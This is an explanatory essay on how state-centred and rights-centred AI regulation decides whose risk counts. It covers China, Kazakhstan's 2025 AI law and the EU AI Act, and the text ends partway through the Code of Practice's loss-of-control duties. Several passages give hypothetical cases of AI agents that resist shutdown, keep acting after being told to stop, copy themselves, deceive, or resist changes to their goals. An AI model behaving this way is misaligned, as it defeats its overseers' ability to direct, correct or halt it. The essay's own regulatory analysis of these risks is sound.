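# Whose risk counts in state-centred and rights-centred AI regulation

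## What state-centred and rights-centred AI regulation mean

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to prevent harm, but they differ in whom or what they mainly aim to protect. The duties in a state-centred framework mainly protect state security, public order or the goals of the state, while those in a rights-centred framework mainly protect the health, safety and rights of individuals. Writers usually cite China as the example of a state-centred framework and the European Union (EU), whose AI Act came into force in August 2024, as the example of a rights-centred one. Russia and the Gulf states are discussed less often and are harder to classify.

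A single chatbot could be called a risk for four different reasons. An employer could use it to sort job applications, and it could mark down applicants with foreign names. It could answer a user's question about a banned political movement with the movement's slogans. A ministry could build a growth plan around it, and the plan could slip because the chatbot works badly or a foreign supplier withdraws it. A later, much more capable version could keep running after its operators have tried to shut it down. A regulator could act on one of these risks without considering the other three.

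### Harm to whom

Regulators commonly define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and the EU's legislators wrote that definition into the AI Act. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results:

risk = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

where p is the probability of a harm and s its severity. People with very different politics can, at least in principle, measure p together. They can put ten thousand questions to the chatbot and count the bad answers. They cannot do the same with s, because nobody can rate how bad an event is without saying for whom it is bad.

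Suppose, for illustration, that testers find the chatbot treating applicants unfairly in 2% of job applications and repeating banned slogans in 2% of political conversations. A regulator concerned with individuals rates the unfair treatment 8 out of 10 and the slogans 0. Multiplying each rating by its frequency gives scores of 0.16 and 0. A regulator concerned with public order rates them 1 and 9, which gives 0.02 and 0.18. The two regulators accept the same test results but would order the company to fix different faults. The regulator concerned with individuals might also count it as a harm if the chatbot refused to discuss the movement behind the slogans, since the user has an interest in free expression.

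The protected party is the person, group or body whose harm counts as a risk in a given document. It may be the state, meaning its security, public order and the authorities' hold on power. It may be the economy, including growth and independence from foreign technology. It may also be individuals, including their health, safety and rights, or humanity as a whole, including future generations.

The parties that AI regulation protects share many risks, and most governments name more than one party. A chatbot that helps someone release a nerve agent, for example, harms all of them. The choice of whom to protect matters when protecting one party harms another. Delay is the clearest case, because a government that mainly protects the economy counts a year of extra testing as a harm and weighs it against the accidents that testing might prevent. The state's own conduct can create a similar conflict,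 as when police use the chatbot to track dissidents, which may protect public order but harms the dissidents.

The phrase "risk-based regulation" does not show whether a system is state-centred or rights-centred. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) compares European food-safety rules with Australian financial supervision and finds that scholars and officials share no definition of the phrase. People apply it to any system in which regulators use risk analysis and categories to guide their decisions. The second part of the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, by doctoral researcher Xiaotong Sun, finds some form of risk ranking in the EU, the United States and China.

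Engineers can't easily keep out of the argument either. In 2025 more than a hundred experts worked on the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research, and deliberately limited it to technical work. Yang, in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*, objects that cultural and political views of "safety" and "risk" determine the goals of that technical work. This seems right about which failures researchers choose to look for, but less convincing about their methods, which a censor and a civil-rights lawyer could both use.

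### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting breakdown of a society, up to human extinction. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The first term describes how bad an outcome is and the second describes a way things go wrong, so either can occur alone. Terrorists who use a perfectly obedient AI system to design a pandemic cause a catastrophe without any loss of control. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that keeps sending emails for an hour after its owner tries to stop it is out of control but does little damage. The serious worry is losing control of a system capable enough to do great harm.

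Catastrophic risks fit poorly into rules designed around an identifiable victim. Such rules assume that someone can notice the harm, complain, and win compensation or at least get the practice stopped. A rejected job applicant can do that, but the victims of a catastrophe are a whole population, perhaps including people not yet born, and afterwards there may be no court to go to. A regulator therefore has to act before the first case, with no past cases from which to estimate the probability. If risk is calculated as severity times probability, the severity is enormous and experts put the probability anywhere from negligible to alarming, so the result depends mostly on which expert the regulator asks.

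Rules about particular uses apply when somebody deploys a system for a listed purpose such as hiring or lending. But a model can have a dangerous capability whatever it is sold for, and a system could escape control inside the developer's laboratory, before the public has used it. Rules about what a chatbot may tell the public would miss that case too. Legislators can address this by attaching duties to the model itself, as the EU did for models that took more than a set amount of computation to train.

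People also disagree about what counts as catastrophic. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) cites the AI safety writer Benjamin Hilton, who counts AI's potential to help authoritarian governments manipulate information and public opinion among its catastrophic risks. If Hilton is right, what one government considers safe AI is something other people should fear. The definition above would cover such a case only if the manipulation did lasting damage on the scale of a society's breakdown. Permanent machine censorship might do such damage, but that would need to be argued.

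### Bradford's three models and their critics

The best-known account of these differences is *Digital Empires* (2024) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford describes the United States, China and the EU as rival powers that each regulate the digital economy in their own way and export their rules.

- The American model is market-driven. It protects free speech and incentives to innovate, and the government steps in mainly for national security.
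- The Chinese model is state-driven. The government pursues technological dominance while keeping social harmony and control over what citizens communicate, and private companies have done much of the surveillance on its behalf.
- The European model is rights-driven. Regulators are there to uphold the fundamental rights of individuals against companies and against the state.

Bradford concedes that each model contains elements of the other two. Her claim is about what each government prioritises when it faces a hard trade-off.

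Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (2025) that this concession makes the theory difficult to test, because a defender can accept any awkward fact and still insist on the central tendency. He therefore looks at what governments do rather than at their rhetoric. The supposedly market-driven United States authorised about $39 billion in manufacturing incentives for computer chips in 2022. The rights-driven EU has a celebrated privacy law, but Huq cites a count by the campaign group noyb in which some 85% of complaints were still awaiting a decision five years on. He thinks Bradford exaggerates the contrast between America and Europe by reading statutes without looking at enforcement. He also complains that the book treats smaller powers as objects of great-power policy, when many write their own rules.

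Huq finds the state-driven model the most persuasive of the three, though for different reasons. Almost any government would say it wants growth and social harmony. Huq argues that China differs in how often it uses censorship, surveillance and market restrictions for political control.

Bradford's three labels are a weak guide to whom a regime protects, because they do not all answer the same question. "Market-driven" describes who makes the decisions, "rights-driven" describes what the rules are for, and "state-driven" can describe either. A government that leaves most things to the market can still protect individuals strictly without mentioning rights. In June 2026 two members of the US Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, floated a draft bill that would take the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level and add a product-safety regime. GW Regulatory Studies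 Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes that regime as consumer protection that corrects market failures and does not proclaim rights. Such a law would be close to the EU's in whom it protects. None of the three labels refers to humanity as a whole, the obvious victim of a loss of control over AI.

Wenlong Li objects that Bradford's typology leaves out conflicts between domestic interests, the gap between what laws say and how they are enforced, and the way rules and industry shape each other. Sun, who reports Li's argument in the first part of the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, thinks events in 2025 and early 2026 support both Bradford and Li, because each regime kept its broad approach while adapting under pressure.

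China illustrates Li's point. Zhang (2024), a professor at the University of Hong Kong, argues that the country's AI rules give the public little protection and send industry a strong signal in favour of growth. Zhang warns that the resulting lag in regulation could lead to accidents or even disasters. The "state" in "state-driven" includes both censors and economic planners, who want different things from a chatbot company. The EU is also divided internally. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes the AI Act as a product-safety law to which the European Parliament added a fundamental-rights agenda against the European Commission's wishes.

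### One word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists distinguish *safety*, the prevention of accidents, from *security*, protection against deliberate attack or abuse. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, and Russian uses *bezopasnost*. A translator has to choose between the two English words each time, so the English reader sees a distinction that is not in the original.

A Chinese draft standard for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) came with an English title that used the word "security". *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "safety" in most places because the translators thought the drafters had accidents and unforeseen problems in mind more than sabotage. The choice is reasonable, and a note explains it, but the result is inconsistent.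 A chapter on training data "security" contains sections on data source "safety" and data content "security". The overview promises "model security", but the relevant chapter is headed "Model Safety Requirements". Counting these words in the translation would therefore measure the translators' choices, not whether Chinese regulators worry more about accidents or attackers.

Neither "safety" nor "security" quite covers the first risk on the drafters' list, which is text that incites people to subvert state power. Such text harms the state, but it need not involve an accident or an attack on the system. Readers can tell from the list, but not from the title, that the risks include harm to the state.

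The same ambiguity has led to a dispute over a pledge that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. The pledge concerns *anquan*, which is translated in its English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, took it as evidence that Chinese and Western developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risk. Colville, at China Media Project, thinks this is too hopeful. Ten of the signatories contributed to the official standards that put political security first, so Colville argues that the word probably has the same meaning in the pledge. That is plausible but uncertain, because the standards govern services for the public, while the tests proposed in the pledge take place during the development of models, and a company could use the word differently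 in the two settings. A list of the harms that the signatories agreed to test for would do more to settle the question than translating the term. Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, argues that the term has begun to include existential risks in Chinese policy documents.

English accounts of Russia's national AI strategy of October 2019 have the same problem. CSET's *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019) lists "security" straight after human rights among the basic principles. The Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky (2024) puts "safety of AI systems" in that place and lists "security of AI systems" separately. Someone who read only the CSET summary might think the principle is about defending the state, while someone who read only Kaspersky's might think it is about reliable products. The only way to tell is to read the sentence under the heading and see who would be harmed.

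### The documents that matter

What a government appears to protect also depends on which of its documents one reads. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation, in most countries, is a rule that a ministry or agency issues, and most of China's AI rules are of this kind. However, an EU "Regulation", such as the AI Act, is legislation that applies directly in every member state. Statutes and regulations are both binding, meaning that authorities can punish people who break them. A technical standard sets out in detail how to meet a requirement. A strategy sets goals and directs money towards them, and an ethical guideline states principles and carries no penalty.

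The categories are less distinct than their names suggest. Standards are often officially voluntary, but Colville reports that companies must meet the Chinese internet regulator's standards before they can legally launch a model. One of these standards calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. CSET's translation of the final generative AI standard includes a caution that it is unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced amid fierce competition. EU lawmakers postponed the duties that relied on technical standards when the bodies writing those standards fell behind. Russia's strategy took effect by presidential decree and, as quoted by Kaspersky, makes its principles mandatory for those who carry it out, which most strategies do not do.

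*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) sensibly concludes that comparisons should cover each country's whole portfolio of documents. A statute may create a duty but leave its operation to later rules, and a strategy may commit a lot of money without giving an injured person any enforceable right. Comparing only the best-known text from each country hides these differences, and comparing different kinds of document is even more misleading. Yang lists being "people-centered", fairness, privacy and controllability among the values in the ethical norms that China's science ministry published in 2021. China's binding 2023 measures on generative AI open their rules with a duty to uphold core socialist values. China's approach therefore looks similar to the EU's if one compares the AI Act with the norms, but opposed to it if one compares the Act with the measures.

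## How to tell whose risk a regulatory document counts

A reader can usually tell whom a document protects by asking seven questions in a fixed order. The first is about legal force, and the rest move from what legislators declare to what companies must do and what happens if they don't.

### Seven questions

1. What legal force does the document have? Start with who issued it and whether any authority can punish people who ignore it, whatever kind of document its title suggests. Check too whether the text is a draft, the version in force, or one that a later amendment has replaced. This question comes first because the value of the other answers depends on it.

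2. Whom does the purpose clause name, and in what order? The purpose clause is the opening provision that says what a document is for. Write down everyone who is supposed to benefit and sort them into the state, the economy, individuals and humanity. Separate ends from means, because promoting AI in order to improve people's lives is a different aim from protecting people's data in order to promote AI. The order is weak evidence, since drafters often copy it from a constitution or an earlier law. It is more telling if one of the four is missing altogether.

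3. How does the document define risk and grade severity? Legislators can grade a system by its use, by its output, by its capabilities or by what would happen if it broke down. Their choice limits which harms can get a high grade at all. On a scale that measures breakdowns, a chatbot that reliably marks down job applicants with foreign names may rank low, because it is working normally. Find the top grade and list the victims in it. Then find out who does the grading, since a company that grades its own product has a reason to grade it low. The grader may also be genuinely unsure. Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, cites an analysis of more than 100 AI systems by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, which rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk and could not decide about the other 40%.

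4. What triggers a duty? The trigger may be a use such as hiring, an audience such as the general public, an event such as an accident, or the size or training compute of a model. The best check is to run a few different harms past the trigger and see which of them set off a duty, and when. A duty that begins with a public launch or a particular use, for example, comes too late for a model that escapes control inside the laboratory.

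5. Who is exempt? Look in the article on scope and also at the exceptions within each ban. Exemptions for hobbyists, researchers and small firms are mostly about cost. Exemptions for the police, the armed forces and the intelligence services matter more here, because those bodies can do things to individuals that no company can. Some documents leave such bodies out entirely, while others allow them a listed exception with a judge's approval. A phrase such as "except where the law provides otherwise" gives individuals very little, since the state can widen the exception by passing another law. An exemption does not always reveal a preference, though. The legislature may have no power over the armed forces, or another statute may already govern them.

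6. Who must be told of harm, who can complain, and who can order a halt? A company that must report accidents to a security ministry serves a different party from one that must inform the injured person. Complaints may be open to individuals, to campaign groups or only to officials. For the power to halt a system, check who holds it and whether they can use it before anyone is hurt. This is the most important check where a document claims to protect humanity. If the preamble mentions humanity but no one has the power to stop a dangerous system in advance, humanity is protected in name only.

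7. What is tested and what is punished? Look for tests with a pass mark, and for penalties, and compare the size of the penalty with the cost of complying. A test shows which harm the authorities are looking for, and a large penalty suggests that they mind about it. A record of actual enforcement, where there is one, is better evidence than either.

### When the purpose clause and the duties disagree

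A document's duties, tests and penalties should count for more than its opening when they point to different protected parties. Legislators can easily list everyone as a beneficiary in a purpose clause. Duties take up companies' money and staff, and companies lobby against the ones they dislike, so the duties that survive show what legislators were prepared to insist on.

Suppose a law opens by affirming the dignity of the user, but its only test is whether a chatbot repeats banned slogans in fewer than 1% of political conversations. A company with one team of engineers and a launch date to meet will have them work on the slogans. A reader who classified the law by its first article would wrongly expect them to work on fair treatment.

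This rule is less reliable when duties are vague, because courts and officials then use the purpose clause to interpret them. If the duty is only to "ensure safety", the purpose clause may be the best available guide to what an inspector will demand. Where officials have wide discretion and courts rarely overrule them, even a careful reading of the duties could be wrong, which is another reason to look for enforcement records.

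### An example: Kazakhstan's AI law

Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is short enough to answer all seven questions about it here. It is a statute that President Tokayev signed on 17 November 2025 and that came into force on 18 January 2026. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) describes it as the first specialised AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, the trade bloc that includes Russia and Kazakhstan.

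Under Article 3, the law's purpose clause, the state regulates AI to develop the technology and spread its use, in order to improve the quality of human life and make the economy more efficient. State security is not among these aims. Article 9 goes further and makes human beings, with their lives, rights and freedoms, the highest value in creating and operating AI systems. Judged by these two articles alone, the law would seem rights-centred with an economic slant.

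The severity scale in Article 17, by contrast, has three grades based on what would happen if the system were disrupted or stopped working. A system is high-risk if that could cause an emergency or significant harm to defence, security, international relations, the economy, infrastructure, users or people's lives. The list includes individuals, but most of it concerns the state and the economy. The system's owner or holder assigns the grade. The scale suits a power-grid controller much better than the hiring chatbot, whose owner could argue that an outage would only inconvenience the personnel department.

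A second scale in the same article grades systems by autonomy. The top grade covers systems whose decisions people cannot correct or cancel, which is close to a definition of loss of control. Parliament left the rules for such systems to other laws.

Most duties apply to anyone who owns or holds an AI system, whatever its size. They must manage its risks throughout its life, keep documentation and support users. Synthetic content, such as a fake video of a real person, must be labelled when it is distributed. Article 17 also bans seven functions, including manipulation that distorts people's behaviour, social scoring, and biometric sorting intended to discriminate. Nearly all the bans protect individuals, but the last covers any output that other Kazakh laws prohibit, so it could protect the state as easily as a citizen.

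The law has no general exemption for the state. Kazakhstan's "special state bodies", meaning its security and intelligence services, are exempt only from the duties to share data with the national AI platform and to build data collections for training. But the bans on social scoring and on detecting emotions without consent allow exceptions under other laws, through the weak wording described under question 5.

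Users can ask the owner to explain results that affect their rights, and they can refuse to deal with an AI system unless a law obliges them to. If owners identify a risk of one of the banned functions, they must act immediately, if necessary by shutting the system down. The statute does not require anyone to report accidents to the ministry in charge of AI. The ministry has general supervisory powers, but no article expressly lets it order a halt.

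The statute requires owners to undergo an audit if they want their high-risk system on an official list of trusted systems. Auditors check the quality and legality of the training data and look for banned functions. Khamidullina and Greshnikov add that high-risk systems in critical infrastructure also need an audit.

Kazakhstan's penalties are in the Code of Administrative Offences, which parliament amended separately. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) describes two offences. One is failing to tell users about synthetic content that could mislead them. The other is failing to manage a high-risk system, so that it damages someone's health, discriminates, violates human rights, spreads prohibited or false information, or does other harm. Ulitin, in *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the first fine for a large company as 432,500 tenge, or about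 $850 at EY's conversion. The fine doubles for a repeat within a year. Khamidullina and Greshnikov think the fines are too small to matter to medium and large businesses, though they expect bad publicity to cost more.

These provisions matter more in combination than individually. The fine for discrimination applies only to high-risk systems, and the scale that determines which systems are high-risk is written largely around the state and the economy. If the chatbot unfairly rejects an applicant, it may not have been graded high-risk, in which case no fine for discrimination applies and the applicant has to rely on civil law or data protection law instead. Kazakhstan's law has a rights-centred list of bans, but the penalties for breaking them are weak, and the more important penalty depends on a partly state-centred test. "Rights-centred" is the closer of the two labels, though it describes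 what the law forbids better than what it is likely to prevent.

### How readings go wrong

Counting words is a tempting but unreliable shortcut, partly because the result depends on the translation. As with the Chinese standard, the English version of the Republic of Kazakhstan's law is inconsistent, translating one Russian phrase as both "safety and reliability" and "security and reliability". Counting also gives a broad principle the same weight as a ban backed by a fine. A simple way to check for these problems is to repeat the count with another translation, or without the chapter on principles, and see whether the ranking changes.

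Another mistake is to cite a draft that parliament later changed. The Mazhilis draft, *Об искусственном интеллекте*, from Kazakhstan's lower house, matches the final law almost word for word, but its Article 18 only required owners to minimise damage and protect the interests of "citizens" and society. Prilepskaya, in *Senate Returns AI Legislation to Majilis with 13 Amendments*, reported that senators wanted owners to prevent harm as well as minimise it. The enacted article requires both, and it refers to "individuals" instead of "citizens". Someone working from the draft would wrongly conclude that the article left out a foreign worker in Almaty. The draft looks signed because the president's name is printed at the bottom, but it has no law number or date.

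Enacted texts also go out of date. According to notes in the official Russian text, a law of 24 June 2026 changes five provisions, including the paragraph with the three risk grades. All five refer to the country's older rules on information systems, so the changes may only update cross-references, but anyone applying the law now should check. In a milder case of the same problem, Al-Maamari's comparison describes the EU's AI Act as "proposed" but gives August 2024 as the date it took effect.

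A summary can misstate whom a law protects without readers noticing. EY describes Kazakhstan's risk grades as based on the impact on "the safety and rights of citizens", but Article 17 of the law refers to the security of users, society and the state. EY's summary therefore makes the law look more rights-centred than it is.

Readers also mistake strategies and voluntary frameworks for law. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes, among other risks, the possibility that AI could try to seize control from humans. The framework is full of "should" and "we encourage", and a standards committee cannot fine anyone. But AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that CSET maintains, marks it as "enacted", with the same date for its proposal and its enactment. A reader who trusted that label might report that Chinese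 developers have a legal duty to prevent an AI takeover. The committee published a second version in September 2025, so a reader who cited V1.0 as current law would be wrong about both its legal status and its currency.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a law ignores a risk when another law covers it. Kazakhstan's AI law contains almost nothing on fully automated decisions, and its Article 21 only refers to the legislation on personal data. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), which Tokayev signed on the same day as the AI law, prohibits fully automated processing of personal data that changes someone's legal rights, unless the person consents or a law allows it. People can object and appeal, and the company must consider an objection within three working days. The act also allows biometric identification in public places without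 consent to protect the constitutional order, public order, human rights, health or morals. The cross-reference therefore leads to both a protection for individuals and a permission useful to the police.

Sometimes a law's silence is a gap because the law it refers to doesn't adequately cover the harm either. Kazakhstan's AI law refers injured people to the Civil Code for compensation, but Khamidullina and Greshnikov note that the Code has no special provisions on damage caused by the autonomous actions of AI systems. They think it is virtually impossible under current law to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault when the harm comes from complex machine learning.

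### Studies that classify many documents

Researchers have also classified AI policies in bulk, which shows what legislators write about more clearly than whom they protect. An early attempt, now mainly of historical interest, is *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which lists 314 types of risk drawn from eight regulatory frameworks in the EU, the United States and China, and from 16 policies of nine companies. According to *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), an AI safety test based on the list, the researchers extracted the risks by hand. They sorted them into 45 groups, then 16, and finally four broad headings: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

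Such a list shows which harms one government mentions and another does not. However, the sample is small and dates from two months before the AI Act came into force. The headings also describe kinds of harm, not victims, so "content safety" could include both a message that endangers a teenager and one that embarrasses a ministry.

Later work covers many more documents. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, used language models to classify more than 950 documents from AGORA. They first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, about 0.6% of the collection, so the trial could easily have missed errors on unusual texts such as a translated Chinese standard. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026) extended the exercise to more than 1,000 documents and added categories for legislative status,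 the stage of an AI system's life and the kind of system covered.

The models give each document a score from 1 to 3 for each of 24 types of risk and 14 economic sectors. A document gets a good score only if it discusses the subject clearly and specifically in at least several sentences. This is much better than counting words, but it still measures how much a document discusses a risk, so a long recommendation can outscore a short ban.

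According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the risks that appear in the most documents include attacks on AI systems, governance failures, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Among the rarest are the welfare of AI systems, risks from interactions between AI systems, environmental harm and the centralisation of power. Centralisation of power is relevant to the protected party, because a government that uses AI to concentrate power may be harming its own citizens. Its low count may mean that governments avoid the subject, but it could also be the silence error on a large scale, because AGORA includes only documents that deal directly and substantively with AI. The collection would leave out a constitution or a general surveillance law that limits the state's power.

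The MIT AI Risk Initiative also acknowledges that most of the documents are American, in English and only proposed, and most of those are federal, so the results do not represent the world. The models also tend to record coverage where a text only uses the language of governance, and the project recommends treating the scores as broad patterns rather than precise measurements. The collection is useful for finding documents when comparing the EU, China, Russia and the Gulf states, but it is a poor sample of their regulation.

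The bias towards America matters less when a study is about America. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reuses the scores to compare what federal documents cover with how vulnerable different sectors are. Al-Maamari instead reads a few texts from the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China more closely. The five criteria are risk mitigation, comprehensiveness, adaptability, transparency and the involvement of outside groups. None of them covers whose harm the rules are meant to prevent, so a regime could score well on all five while protecting mainly its own government.

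A large study of protected parties would have to classify each duty separately, recording who is harmed if a company ignores it, whether the duty is binding, and what the penalty is. The work would be slow, and people would disagree about many entries. Kazakhstan's labelling rule, for example, protects the viewer whom a fake video deceives, the person whose face is in it, and a government worried about rumours before an election, so two careful readers could reasonably classify it differently.

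## How the EU AI Act defines risk

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Regulation 2024/1689) contains two definitions of risk. The general definition covers any harm, and legislators applied it mainly to uses of AI that could hurt individuals, such as hiring or policing. The definition of "systemic risk" covers large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which other companies build into their products. Loss of control over AI became a legal concern in the EU mainly through this second definition, which legislators added after the original proposal.

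The largest fines under the Act are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act in 43 numbered points. Earlier copies of the Act are therefore no longer current, and commentary written before then often gives the wrong dates.

### A market law that protects individuals

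Article 1, the purpose clause, begins and ends with economic aims and places the protection of individuals between them. It aims for a better-functioning internal market, wider use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. Fundamental rights here include democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The clause does not mention state security, or humanity as a whole, since it concerns harmful effects "in the Union".

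Article 1 of the Act mentions the internal market before health, safety and fundamental rights, but this order reflects the EU's limited powers more than its priorities. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. They give it no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, but they let it harmonise market rules, and the Act rests mainly on that power. The European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore argues that separate national rules could have fragmented the market. Most of the Act's duties concern harm to people, although Article 1 alone might make it look economy-centred.

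Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not define harm, specify who might suffer it or set a scale. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the official text as amended to July 2026, shows that the Omnibus did not change this definition. The potential victims appear in the articles that sort AI systems into grades, which repeatedly use the phrase "health, safety or fundamental rights".

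### Banned, high-risk and other uses

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the Act's lists, distinguishes four grades: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk.

Article 5 bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk. The 2024 text had eight bans, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading the emotions of employees or pupils. The Omnibus added two more, one on systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

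Several bans restrict the state. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They also need a national law that permits it and approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Kazakhstan's law, by contrast, lets any other law create an exception to its ban on social scoring. The EU's exceptions still place some burden on passers-by for the sake of public security, but police cannot add to them.

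An AI system can become high-risk by two routes. It may be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device, or be such a product itself. Otherwise its intended use must appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and welfare benefits
- law enforcement
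- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A chatbot that sorts job applications is high-risk because recruitment is on the list in Annex III. Its provider (the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) must manage the chatbot's risks, examine the training data for bias, keep records and design the chatbot so that people can oversee and stop it. The provider usually checks its own compliance. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor.

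Kazakhstan's scale grades a system by what would happen if it broke down, but Annex III can grade a system as high-risk even when it works exactly as its owner wants. The Act has no grade for politically unwelcome answers, unless someone intends the system to influence an election. Providers must tell users that they are talking to a machine, which is the main duty at the transparency grade.

Article 6(3) is a filter that releases some Annex III systems from the high-risk grade if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify by doing one of four things:

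- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
- preparing material for someone else's assessment

The filter would probably exempt software that only converts CVs into a standard layout. Any system that profiles people stays high-risk, and scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling, so the filter would not exempt the hiring chatbot. The provider decides whether the filter applies, but must document the reasons, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. The Omnibus shortened the registration form.

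Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Article 27 requires them to describe how they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what harm it could do to them, who will oversee it and what will happen if things go wrong. They then notify the national authority. The Omnibus lets them reuse parts of a data protection assessment and calls on the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, to supply a questionnaire.

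The duty to assess effects on rights covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers. Rejected applicants therefore benefit from the provider's duties, but nobody has to assess how the chatbot affects rights in their workplace unless data protection law requires something similar.

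### Complaints and serious incidents

Anyone who thinks that a company has broken the Act, whether or not they were harmed, can complain to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that polices unsafe products. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on most kinds of Annex III system can also demand an explanation of the AI's role in it. The Act gives no right to compensation, so people seeking it have to rely on other law.

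National bodies that enforce rights, such as equality bodies, can ask to see documents that the Act requires. Since the Omnibus, they have had to make these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the company if necessary. The rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Article 3(49) counts four kinds of result as serious:

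- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's list of serious incidents covers unlawful discrimination by a chatbot as well as deaths. This is strong evidence that the Act protects individuals, and it is unusual for product-safety law. The list is much less useful for warning of a loss of control, because it only includes incidents that cause harm. A system that resisted shutdown for an hour and hurt nobody would not normally qualify.

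### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal assigned risk levels to AI systems according to their use. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. A model that could write poems, code and legal advice did not fit a list of uses, so legislators added a separate chapter that sets duties for providers of such models, whatever the models are used for.

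Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the models.

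The Act's definition of systemic risk adds two interests to those listed in Article 1: public security, which is partly the state's concern, and society as a whole, which is the closest the Act comes to protecting humanity. But Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks "at Union level", so the law protects humanity only to the extent that a catastrophe would affect Europeans.

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it does if its training used more than a set amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the condition, or once the provider knows that it will. Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to meet documentation and copyright duties, and Article 54 generally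 requires those based outside the EU to have a representative inside it.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and attack.

None of these articles mentions loss of control. Recital 110, in the explanatory preamble, comes closest, referring to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves. The European Commission uses similar language in its questions and answers on general-purpose models. Recitals guide interpretation but impose no duties. A voluntary code covers loss of control in more detail.

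### What a signatory must do about loss of control

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how a provider can meet Article 55. Independent experts wrote it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. As CSET summarises it, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but have some discretion over which to include.

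The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably. Among the possible causes are deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and AI systems that improve other AI systems. A signatory has to do the following about it:

1. **Write a framework.** The company sets capability levels for loss of control, called tiers, and describes the safeguards that each would require. It estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far. The framework must be final at least two weeks before the model goes on sale, and the AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days of that.

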